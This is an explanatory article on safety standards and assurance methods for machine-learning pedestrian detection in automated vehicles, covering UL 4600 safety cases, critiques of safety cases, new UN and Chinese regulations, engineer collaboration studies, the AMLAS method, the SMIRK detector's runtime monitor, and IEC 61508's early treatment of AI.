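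The certificate therefore applies to how Mobileye develops emergency braking. It does not show that the system works in a particular car, or that it misses fewer than a certain number of pedestrians. Mobileye's chief safety officer, Almog Shany, similarly described the audit as a check of reproducible processes, systematic risk assessment and clear responsibilities. Gasgoo gives no acceptance criterion, test distance or error rate.

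A buyer can reasonably conclude from the certificate that Mobileye has an organised way of looking for cases like the low sun and the mattress. Like the label "ASIL D software", the certificate doesn't show how many such cases are left, and the buyer would need the validation results to learn that.

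## Why does UL 4600 ask for an argument instead of a test?

A team that follows ISO 21448 finishes with test results, an estimate of the remaining risk and a recommendation about release. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, concentrates on the reasoning that connects the results to the recommendation. The developer must set out this reasoning in a safety case, and an assessor checks whether it is sound. According to its publisher, Underwriters Laboratories (2020), UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no rules for road testing.

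### From a talk to a standard

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is best known for safety standards for ordinary products. On 26 April 2018, less than six weeks after the Tempe crash, it held an event where Mike Wagner spoke about developing self-driving cars. Wagner ran Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of autonomous systems. He and Philip Koopman had written the 2016 paper on monitor/actuator pairs. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* recounts that Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at UL, began discussing a new standard with Wagner after the event. Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, became the standard's lead technical contributor.

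A panel of 31 experts approved the text after hundreds of outside comments. The members came from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, as well as Nissan, Intel, the insurer Liberty Mutual, the US Department of Transportation, several universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. UL published the 281-page first edition on 1 April 2020.

The second edition, published in March 2022, gave the independent assessor more to do. The third, published in March 2023, added driverless trucks, mostly through new examples, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's catalogue still listed the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

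In 2020 the industry had not agreed on which sensors a driverless car needs or how to test one, so the panel had no common procedure to write down. Developers would also have tuned their cars to any fixed test, and a car that stops for the test dummy may still miss a person carrying a mattress. "We're standardizing the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. Developers still have to test under UL 4600, but they choose the tests and must explain why those tests are enough.

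### Claims, prompts and assessors

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this shuttle is acceptably safe on this route", and breaks it into smaller claims that somebody can check. Test reports, analyses and reviews serve as evidence for the smallest claims. The argument explains why the evidence supports each small claim, and why the small claims together support the large one.

Most of the standard's 281 pages help the developer avoid forgetting anything. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of points to consider, called "prompt elements", which the standard grades as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The points include lightning hitting a moving vehicle and the difficulty of detecting black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. In one example, reproduced by the engineering reference site GlobalSpec, several injured people at the exits of a building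 all call driverless taxis to take them to hospital. Koopman says a team only has to deal with the points that matter for its vehicle. The lists are also deliberately incomplete, and the team must add whatever its vehicle and operational design domain require.

This arrangement preserves the record of past failures that safety engineers value, without prescribing how to build a car. Its weak point is the definition of "safe". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that an item is safe under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, which the developer writes. Two companies could therefore both conform to the standard while accepting quite different numbers of injuries.

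UL 4600 makes it harder to hide risk by splitting it across many hazards. ISO 26262 rates each hazard separately, so a car could have a hundred hazards that are each tolerable and still be dangerous overall. UL 4600 judges the risk of the whole vehicle and highly recommends adding the individual risks together.

The developers first check their own case. An independent assessor then examines its form and, since 2022, its technical substance, as Koopman explains in *ANSI/UL 4600 Version 2 (2022)* on his blog, Safe Autonomy. The assessor may work for the same company, at arm's length from the developers, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside body. Nobody issues a special certificate when the assessor signs off, and Koopman says "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

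### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK would fall outside UL 4600 because it assists a human driver. But suppose a company puts a similar camera network and a lidar that detects obstacles into a slow driverless shuttle. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company decides that the shuttle may overlook at most one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who step into its path. Its engineers argue that the camera network misses at most one in 100 and that the lidar also misses at most one in 100. If the two fail independently, they both miss the same person at most

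$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of the time. As evidence for the camera, they report that the network missed 8 people in 2,000 recorded encounters, or 0.4%. A data log states that nobody used these recordings for training.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements taken during the vehicle's working life that show whether the safety case still holds. According to slides by Edge Case Research (2020), these should show whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the case are true, and whether data from the field look as expected. For the shuttle, staff count how often the lidar finds a pedestrian whom the camera network missed. If the case is right, this should happen for at most 1% of the pedestrians the lidar finds, but after three months the figure is 2%.

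An engineer looks for the cause and finds that the data log is wrong. Of the 2,000 test recordings, 1,600 had also been in the training set. All eight of the network's misses came from the other 400, so its miss rate on recordings it had not been trained on was 2%.

| Claim | Evidence | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The test recordings played no part in training | Data log | False |
| The camera network misses at most 1 in 100 | 8 misses in 2,000 recordings | Withdrawn, because the rate is about 2 in 100 |
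| The lidar misses at most 1 in 100 | Tests on a closed track | Unaffected |
| The two fail independently | Design review | Unaffected |
| The shuttle overlooks at most 1 in 10,000 | Multiplication of the two rates | Withdrawn, because the result is now 2 in 10,000 |

Because the argument is written down, the engineers can see which claims relied on the log, and they don't have to repeat the lidar tests. But the top-level claim has failed, so the company can no longer justify running the shuttle as before. It could retrain the network and test it on new recordings, or restrict the service to conditions in which the camera does better. It could also declare that 2 in 10,000 is acceptable. That is the easiest option, and since the developer defines what counts as safe, the assessor has to ask why the company changed the limit only after the shuttle had failed to meet it.

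The indicator counts pedestrians whom one sensor found and the other missed, so it can never count a person whom both missed. The count would also fall, and so seem to improve, if the lidar became dirty and stopped finding the difficult cases. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that many indicators have been published, but often without an explanation of how each one contributes to safety. They propose writing that explanation into the safety case and adding "meta-SPIs" that check whether the indicators perform as expected. On the shuttle, a meta-SPI could track how many objects the lidar reports per kilometre and raise an alarm if the number drops.

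### Training data and the freedom to choose

A false data log matters under UL 4600 because the standard treats data as a possible source of harm. The text reproduced by GlobalSpec covers the effects of inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased data, including machine learning training data, test data and field reports, as well as imprecise simulation models. According to the Edge Case Research slides, when an indicator raises an alarm, the fix may require changes to the training data.

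The standard also has sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) looked at the version the panel voted on. Under that version, to support a claim that perception works acceptably, the developer had to report at least the rates of false negatives (missed objects) and false positives (ghost objects), and could add other metrics. The shuttle's safety case above would be incomplete on this point because it gives no false positive rate.

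Machine learning practitioners already measure these two rates. Under UL 4600 they can use their usual scores as evidence, which they could hardly do under the software rules of ISO 26262. But they have to state what each score is meant to show and why the test images resemble what the vehicle will encounter on the road. The standard doesn't specify how low the rates must be.

Developers had good reasons to like a technology-neutral standard. Prince says that it doesn't require lidar, for example, so a company that relies on cameras can use it. A company can also replace one network with a completely different one and keep the parts of its safety case that don't depend on the change. Nat Beuse, who was Uber's head of safety and sat on the panel, praised the "rapid iteration" in UL's way of developing standards. The standard also set no numerical limit that a developer could fail. But Koopman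 says this freedom doesn't extend to a company's argument that its vehicle is safe, which must follow the standard's rules.

### The Nimrod and Leveson's objection

An explanation can follow every rule and still be wrong, especially when its writers have already made up their minds. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. Its producers finished it in March 2005. About a year and a half later, on 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

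The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the main dangers. He found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). Writing the safety case became a matter of paperwork. He criticised many other Ministry of Defence safety cases for being too long, using obscure language and failing to concentrate on major hazards.

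A company with a large driverless fleet could easily make the same assumption. Thirty years of flying and 100 million miles without a death are both real evidence, but we can learn little from either about a rare fault that has not yet caused a fire.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in engineered systems, went further and questioned safety cases themselves. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) is the paper most often cited against them. Its main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is safe. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a system safety mailing list that summarises the paper's arguments, adds that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the safety case. It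 also questions whether regulators would have the expertise to judge each argument individually, and favours prescriptive rules based on past experience.

Part of this criticism is weaker than it looks. Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but Peter Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if the claim is true, it proves little, since an industry may adopt safety cases because its work is dangerous. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other objections for starting from false premises, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible problem. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely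 difficult or even impossible.

Leveson's alternative also suits driverless cars less well than it suits older machines. Prescriptive rules work when a long record of accidents shows what to prescribe, and in 2020 driverless cars had only a short one. A regulator could have turned some lessons from Tempe into rules, such as never discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions, but few such lessons were available.

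Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his advice that they should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), he compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. That is sensible advice for an individual engineer, but it offers little protection when a company is under pressure to meet a launch date.

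### Looking for reasons the argument may fail

UL 4600 relies first on the independent assessor, but the Nimrod case shows that independent review can offer little protection. BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a separate company, served as independent adviser, yet the errors still got through. An assessor employed by the developer has even more reason to go along with the others. Reading a finished argument from top to bottom is also a poor way to notice what it leaves out.

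A more promising method is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument may fail. In the shuttle's safety case, one defeater of the camera claim would be "some test recordings were also in the training set". Anyone who had written it down before launch could have checked it in an afternoon by comparing the files.

Another defeater concerns the claim that camera and lidar fail independently. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out from behind a parked lorry, hidden from both sensors until it is too late to stop. The shuttle then overlooks about

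$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}+\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{11}{10{,}000}$$

of the pedestrians in its path, eleven times the limit. Here every test result could be accurate and the data log could be true. The mistake is in the multiplication, which no further testing of either sensor alone would reveal.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this search into a method called Assurance 2.0. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which every step in the argument must be one of five types. In the shuttle's case, turning "acceptably safe" into "at most one in 10,000" is a concretion, because it makes an abstract claim specific. Dividing that claim between the camera and the lidar is a decomposition, and multiplying their rates is a calculation. Using the recordings to support a miss rate is evidence incorporation.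 The fifth type, substitution, replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. The engineers would need it to get from "misses few people in the recordings" to "misses few people on the route".

Each step can have a side claim, which states why the step is valid. The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently, so the engineers would have to write down that assumption and defend it. For each defeater, they must either show that it is wrong or accept it openly as a remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", the point at which no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

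That is a demanding requirement for a vehicle on public roads, where ISO 21448 assumes that some hazardous scenarios remain unknown. Chen and colleagues also list unsolved problems, including how to measure confidence, what to do with remaining doubts, and how to handle defeaters and confirmation bias in practice. They want to make omissions less likely by using templates that cover requirements, testing and the period after launch. For each stage within these phases, the team works through six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. One author works for Wayve, and the paper's case study is a car driven by a single end-to-end network.

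The method partly answers Leveson's objection. It gives somebody the job of attacking the argument, which a conventional safety case does not, and it leaves a record of the doubts the team considered. But someone has to think of a defeater first, and a team convinced that its shuttle is safe will think of weak ones and refute them easily. It would help to give the job to people who gain nothing from the launch. Performance indicators also help, because the shuttle's 2% figure appears in the data whether or not anybody suspected the log.

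### What developers have published

Uber's self-driving unit published a "Safety Case Framework" on 16 July 2019, sixteen months after the Tempe crash and before UL 4600 existed. It used a Creative Commons licence so that other companies could reuse the framework. The top-level claim was that Uber's vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads. Beuse told Mobility Engineering that nobody can design a vehicle from UL 4600, and that anyone who picks it up has work to do.

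Waymo at first kept more distance from UL 4600. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it a "suggested standard" and stresses that it prescribes no overall design process. In 2023 Waymo published *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which describes how the company builds a safety case. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, announced in May 2025 that it had completed its safety case and begun driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston.

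Neither company released the complete case with its evidence, so outsiders can see which claims the developers consider important but can't check for false data logs. Since UL 4600 is voluntary and companies don't have to announce that they conform to it, nobody outside the industry can count how many do.

### The safety case becomes law

Government regulators can demand to see what the public can't. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on draft international rules that require manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that, at an earlier session, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring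 in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to make it national law. Both cover Level 3 systems as well as fully driverless ones, so their scope is wider than UL 4600's.

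UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The treaty procedure for Regulation No. 185 takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The regulation therefore can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

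Unlike UL 4600, the UN rules set a level of safety. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or its designated assessor reviews the safety case. In principle, developers can no longer define "safe" themselves. In practice, the comparison is difficult because there is no reliable crash rate for careful drivers alone. Manufacturers will have to argue scenario by scenario that their system is safe enough, and authorities will need people who can judge those arguments. Leveson's doubt about regulators' expertise therefore fully applies here.

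China has combined the argument with a test. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles but not automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the authorities published it on 30 July 2026 and the industry ministry announced it on 4 August. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety dossier, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. The system must again perform at the level of a competent, attentive human driver.

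The third-party tests protect against false claims in a way that an audit of documents can't. An independent tester who showed the shuttle new pedestrians could have found the 2% miss rate before launch. The tests can't cover everything the dossier covers, and a developer may still tune its cars to them, but the developer no longer controls all the evidence. The Chinese standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

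## What happened when the two groups worked on the same projects?

A safety case for a pedestrian detector needs both safety engineers, who know which mistakes are dangerous, and machine learning practitioners, who know what went into the network. Researchers have studied their collaboration mainly through interviews and workshops, and much of this research comes from one circle of institutes and companies in Sweden. Markus Borg, first author of the SMIRK paper, also co-wrote four of the five Swedish studies described below.

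### Six workshops and 49 questionnaires

The collaboration that led to SMIRK began in 2016, when the research institute RISE joined Volvo's truck and car companies and two engineering firms, QRTech and Semcon, in a project called SMILE. In *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues report on six workshops with industry experts, a review of 64 research papers and a survey.

Robustness came up in most of the workshop discussions. Engineers formally define it as the degree to which a component works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. In the workshops it usually meant "something you can trust". The organisers found it useful to work through the example of a camera system that detects animals, which can detect an animal that is there, miss it, report one that isn't there, or correctly report nothing. A robust system would then avoid both kinds of mistake,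 even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. The participants still had no agreed way to specify how many mistakes are acceptable. They also couldn't say whether a misclassification might count as a hardware failure, which would have given it a target rate under ISO 26262.

The survey reached 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in July and August 2017, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine learning, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The researchers recruited people through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and none of the 49 considered themselves an expert in machine learning. The survey therefore doesn't show how machine learning specialists saw people in safety-critical work.

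The papers that Borg and colleagues reviewed mostly proposed mathematical proofs, control theory or statistical methods, but the practitioners preferred simulated tests, which 18 of them called extremely promising. None of the solutions in the papers addressed how to write requirements for a learned component.

Nearly half of the papers dated from 2002 to 2007, when aerospace researchers were trying out neural networks in flight controllers. Borg's group recommended that the car industry learn from that work. The group also contrasted the "Wild West" spirit of deep learning research with the conservatism of safety engineering. This contrast is the group's impression, since the study didn't measure attitudes, though many people in both fields would recognise it.

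Some of the same researchers presented the problem to a wider audience in May 2018, at the first international workshop on software engineering for AI in autonomous systems, in Gothenburg. There, Henriksson, Borg and Englund proposed three changes to ISO 26262 that they considered critical, in *Automotive safety and machine learning* (2018).

### Words with several meanings

Safety engineers and machine learning practitioners already used "validation" differently, and the SMIRK documents add a third meaning. The "requirements validation results" in them came from a meeting where reviewers went through a document. The safety case also uses "verification data" for what a machine learning practitioner would call the final test set.

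The term "false positive" caused more trouble, because the test also counted real pedestrians with badly drawn boxes as false positives. Borg and colleagues solved this by using the term only for the network's output and "ghost braking" for what the car does. They also had to drop the familiar "false positive rate", which divides the number of false alarms by the number of cases where nothing was there. An image contains countless places without a pedestrian, so the rate has no meaning for a detector that draws boxes.

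People also disagreed about what a requirement is. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included machine learning engineers, system architects, testers and a system safety engineer. One described the classical method of starting from a limit such as one collision in a billion hours, drawing up an architecture, and dividing the limit among its parts. Another said this would be impossible for an autonomous vehicle, and that their team would start with rough requirements and learn from road tests how the car should behave.

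The second view is hard for a safety engineer to accept, because a requirement derived from the tests can't also serve as an independent check on them. But ISO 21448 allows something close to it, since a team that discovers a new hazardous scenario updates its specification. The problem arises when a team changes a requirement because the network failed it. If the team wrote down its reason for each change, an assessor could tell the two cases apart.

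Shared documents can help with differences in vocabulary. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documentation at every level of the system, in terms that all roles understand. But writing it takes time. One practitioner quoted in the study reported having four machine learning scientists for every software engineer, so the engineers could spare little time to help them.

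### Who decides what the data should contain?

A requirement for the car goes through several translations before it reaches the person who labels the images. One of the 19 interviewees could work out from the car's function roughly how accurate its perception had to be, but not how precisely people had to draw the boxes on the images. That depends on the software, so the developers had to work it out. The interviewee said that things easily get lost in so many translations.

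Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, analysed the same interviews for findings about data, then discussed the findings with 25 people from industry. Because the two papers share interviews, agreement between them doesn't count as confirmation. The researchers found that carmakers direct their suppliers through written specifications, but that the industry had no common way to specify data or labels. One interviewee received requirements such as never missing a pedestrian, and had to turn them into something feasible for each component. Carmakers also pressed suppliers for better-defined measures of quality, which the suppliers found very hard to provide.

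When nobody settles the details of labelling, annotators can interpret the instructions differently. One developer had hundreds of annotators who did, so the same type of object had one label in one image and another in the next. This was a bigger problem than a box drawn two pixels too wide, which is easy to check. The workshop participants ranked consistency as the most pressing labelling problem, but it got only five of the 31 votes on labelling (16%), and several other problems got four.

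A separate study, *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), included more people with a safety background. Its ten interviewees came from the car and telecommunications industries and from research, and they included a functional safety manager and a researcher in functional safety. Five of the ten said that the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which teams often chose out of habit. One interviewee's team had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and didn't know what that meant. Vague requirements like this also occur outside machine learning, and safety engineers have long experience in making them precise.

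Some of the obstacles were commercial. One interviewee had to treat a network as a black box because the supplier wouldn't disclose the details. That is awkward for a carmaker because it needs to trace its safety case back to the training data. Another interviewee's company had responded by choosing suppliers it could talk to, even if they weren't the cheapest, so that company and supplier could change the specification without renegotiating the contract each time.

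### When is a model finished?

Safety engineers can stop when the product meets its requirements and the assessor has no further objections, but a network can nearly always score a little higher with more data. In the Swedish interviews, one participant asked whether finding 99% of pedestrians would be good enough for functional safety, or whether a detector that finds all of them could be acceptable if half of its reports were false. The researchers couldn't publish any company's actual targets because of confidentiality.

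Research outside the car industry suggests that this uncertainty is common. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and two co-authors, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people from 28 organisations. Most interviewees were data scientists or software engineers, so the study is only indirect evidence about safety engineers. Thirteen organisations built the model first, then designed a product around it. Another thirteen started with the product, and two worked on both in parallel. Model builders rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. One project manager wanted to promise customers no false positives, and a data scientist had to explain that this wouldn't work.

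Nineteen interviewees said they struggled to estimate how long a model would take because they couldn't know in advance which experiments would succeed. Some teams released a weaker model when they ran out of time. A weaker model may be tolerable for forecasting sales, but in an emergency braking system it would fail to detect more pedestrians. Both organisations that worked in parallel seem to have had fewer such problems, since their data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, but two organisations are too few to prove that this was the reason.

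More recent evidence points the same way but is no more direct. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), a study of the semiconductor industry, cites earlier research in which software engineers prioritised architecture and deployment, while data scientists prioritised experiments and data analysis. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) analyses job advertisements. In 60.3% of those that mention collaboration, employers ask for work across professional boundaries, and in only 28.2% do they ask for teamwork. The colleagues named are mostly engineers, product managers, designers and experts in the field of application. Employers evidently see a need for collaboration across professions, but the advertisements don't show whether the people they hired worked well together.

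### AMLAS, stage by stage

In 2021, the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method meant to give both professions a common procedure. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the safety case for the learned component. The developers of AMLAS gave the SMIRK team a workshop but took no part in applying the method. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first outsiders to apply it comprehensively.

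Safety engineers do most of the safety assurance scoping. They describe the system and its surroundings and decide which safety requirements the learned component must meet. For SMIRK, they assigned both hazards to the component that recognises pedestrians.

In the **safety requirements** stage, the two professions translate these into testable properties of the network. The SMIRK team set its numerical limits at this stage and added requirements for robustness. For example, the network must recognise people in any upright pose but need not recognise someone sitting or lying on the road. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read the document from an assigned perspective, then met to compare notes. They added two requirements: neither a pedestrian's size nor their appearance may affect recognition.

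**Data management** answers the question that troubled the Swedish interviewees. The team writes requirements for the data under four headings:

| Heading | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|
| Relevant | Every image shows a road from the position of the car's camera |
| Complete | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Balanced | Both sexes and different ages are represented |
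| Accurate | No box is more than 10% larger than it needs to be |

SMIRK's developers borrowed many of these requirements from an earlier project but removed the word "sufficient" because it left too much open to interpretation. To check the balance of their data, they compared their images with Swedish accident statistics. Adult men made up 57% of the pedestrians in fatal accidents and 50% of the SMIRK data. For adult women, the figures were 31% and 37.5%. The team had raised women's share of the data to reduce the risk of gender bias.

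During **model learning**, practitioners train the network, test it internally and keep a log of their choices. One choice is the score they use to pick which version of the network to keep. The standard score for SMIRK's type of network gives 90% of the weight to a measure that rewards very exact boxes. SMIRK's developers used only average precision with the looser requirement of 50% overlap, because it was easier to explain in a safety case. It also suits emergency braking, which doesn't need an exact box. They advise the whole team to agree on this score because it determines which mistakes the network will make.

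**Model verification** is the independent test, in which SMIRK's testers also separately examined groups such as children and running pedestrians. In **model deployment**, the team puts the network into the complete system, tests it in realistic scenarios, and records which errors to expect. At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

The stages give safety engineers the traceable requirements and independent test they are used to, and let practitioners keep training and testing in a loop. The SMIRK team built a prototype before adopting the method, and felt that this had sped up the later safety work. But nobody built a second SMIRK without AMLAS for comparison, so the project shows that a mixed team can complete the method, but not that it makes a system safer.

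Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for requiring expensive evidence and a lot of manual work, and for concentrating on development while giving too little guidance on models that continue to learn in use. They were promoting their own framework, but the SMIRK project supports their first complaint, because even a pedestrian detector for an empty country road needed the full set of documents. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error from rewards.

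### Whom did SMIRK's monitor reject?

SMIRK's most original part is its runtime monitor, the second network that rejects unfamiliar images. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. SMIRK's version squeezes the picture of a detected object into 1,024 numbers, about 3% of the original. It learned to do this with pictures of pedestrians, so it should restore a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. If the original has the pixel values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the restored picture has $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$, the error is

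$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The monitor rejects the object if $e$ is above 0.004. It then keeps rejecting that object, whatever the later images show.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. That worked for big changes such as nightfall or fog, but a cone took up too little of the image to affect the result. They then cut out the detected object and stretched it to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The monitor still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

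In the independent test, the monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had mistaken for a person. It also rejected real people, and the published results for separate groups reveal who they were. The test used three human figures, each in about 67,500 images:

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
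| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Most misses of the child were at more than 80 metres, where SMIRK's requirements don't apply. The monitor's additional misses were all within 50 metres, and 92% of them were images of the construction worker, probably because of his clothes. The autoencoder was trained on images of two men and a woman in casual or business dress, so a man dressed for roadworks may have differed from those images as much as a cone did.

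This affects the safety case. With the monitor, SMIRK stayed within its 7% limit on pedestrians missed within 50 metres, but the published counts imply a rate of about 9% for the construction worker alone. The team checked the limits separately for children, whom it considered the most difficult group, and SMIRK passed. It would have failed the same check for the worker. The paper's log of expected errors includes distant children, people partly outside the image and the monitor's weakness at close range, but not the worker. SMIRK braked immediately in all four of his scenarios in the full driving tests, so the rejected images didn't matter there, but they might on a real road, where road workers spend more time standing than almost anyone else.

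One of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed about monitors had warned of this effect, saying that a monitor makes the system safer in some ways but reduces the share of real objects the system detects. Another interviewee disliked shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and thought the two should provide safety together. SMIRK's results support both views. A monitor trained on the same narrow data as the detector can fail in the same cases as the detector, or in additional ones.

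### What the SMIRK team admits

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their demonstration. Almost nothing in the simulated scenes except the clouds varies unless someone scripts it, so the scenes contained few of the things that might resemble a pedestrian on a real road. All the human figures had the same radar signature, and the geometric shapes shared a simplified one. The team wrote SMIRK in Python, which is convenient for research but a poor choice for safety-critical software in a car. They also tested SMIRK as the only assistance system in the vehicle, while a real car has several that share sensors and brakes. They expect their requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change the most.

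The team's account of working together is a recollection by the people involved, but some of it would be hard to learn any other way. No partner volunteered to store the 185 gigabytes of images after the project ended, and AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, agreed to do so only after long negotiations. The companies were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To get the safety case published, the team largely removed the records of which partner had contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens their work, which otherwise relies on traceability.

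## How did IEC 61508 go from advising against AI to accepting some of it?

SMIRK's developers could follow a method written for learned components. Engineers working to IEC 61508, the general standard behind ISO 26262, had much less guidance. The standard's software tables mention AI in only one row, which discourages using it above SIL 1. That row covers something much narrower than AI in general, although some engineers read IEC 61508 as banning AI altogether.

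### What the row was about

Part 3 of IEC 61508 rates software techniques for each SIL. The December 1997 draft (IEC, 1997) lists "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" among the options for a software architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "NR" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, which means the standard positively advises against it. A team may still use an NR technique, but must write down its reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

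Part 7 of the 2000 edition, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), describes the technique as using AI to help a running system forecast faults, correct them and plan maintenance. Engineers might derive the AI's rules directly from the specification and check them against it. The further reading is a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people. A pedestrian detector doesn't use such rules or correct faults.

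Part 7 gives no explicit reason for the technique's bad grade, but it refers to a warning about error-correcting codes. These codes can correctly repair only some errors, so a safety system should normally discard faulty data. Self-repairing software has a similar weakness, because a wrong repair may be more dangerous than a shutdown.

The committee did not oppose every use of AI. Part 7 also describes the "safety bag", an independent computer that stops the main one from doing anything dangerous. Its only reference for this technique is a 1980s paper, "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety". The 1997 draft recommends safety bags from SIL 2 upwards.

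An engineer with a neural network would probably have looked for AI in the tables, found this row and taken it as the answer. Other parts of the standard support this broader reading better than the row does. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, tells students that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, and bases this on the properties the standard expects of safety software, which include a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. All four are difficult to achieve with a trained network, so Lundteigen's conclusion describes practice fairly, even though the row on fault correction doesn't establish it.

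### Neural networks at York and NASA

Some safety researchers were already studying neural networks when the first edition appeared. At the University of York, Gary Morgan and Jim Austin wrote about safety-critical networks in the mid-1990s. In 2003 Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, also at York, set out a safety argument in which a developer would have to show that the network maps inputs to outputs safely, behaves predictably and repeatably, tolerates faulty inputs, and never produces a hazardous output.

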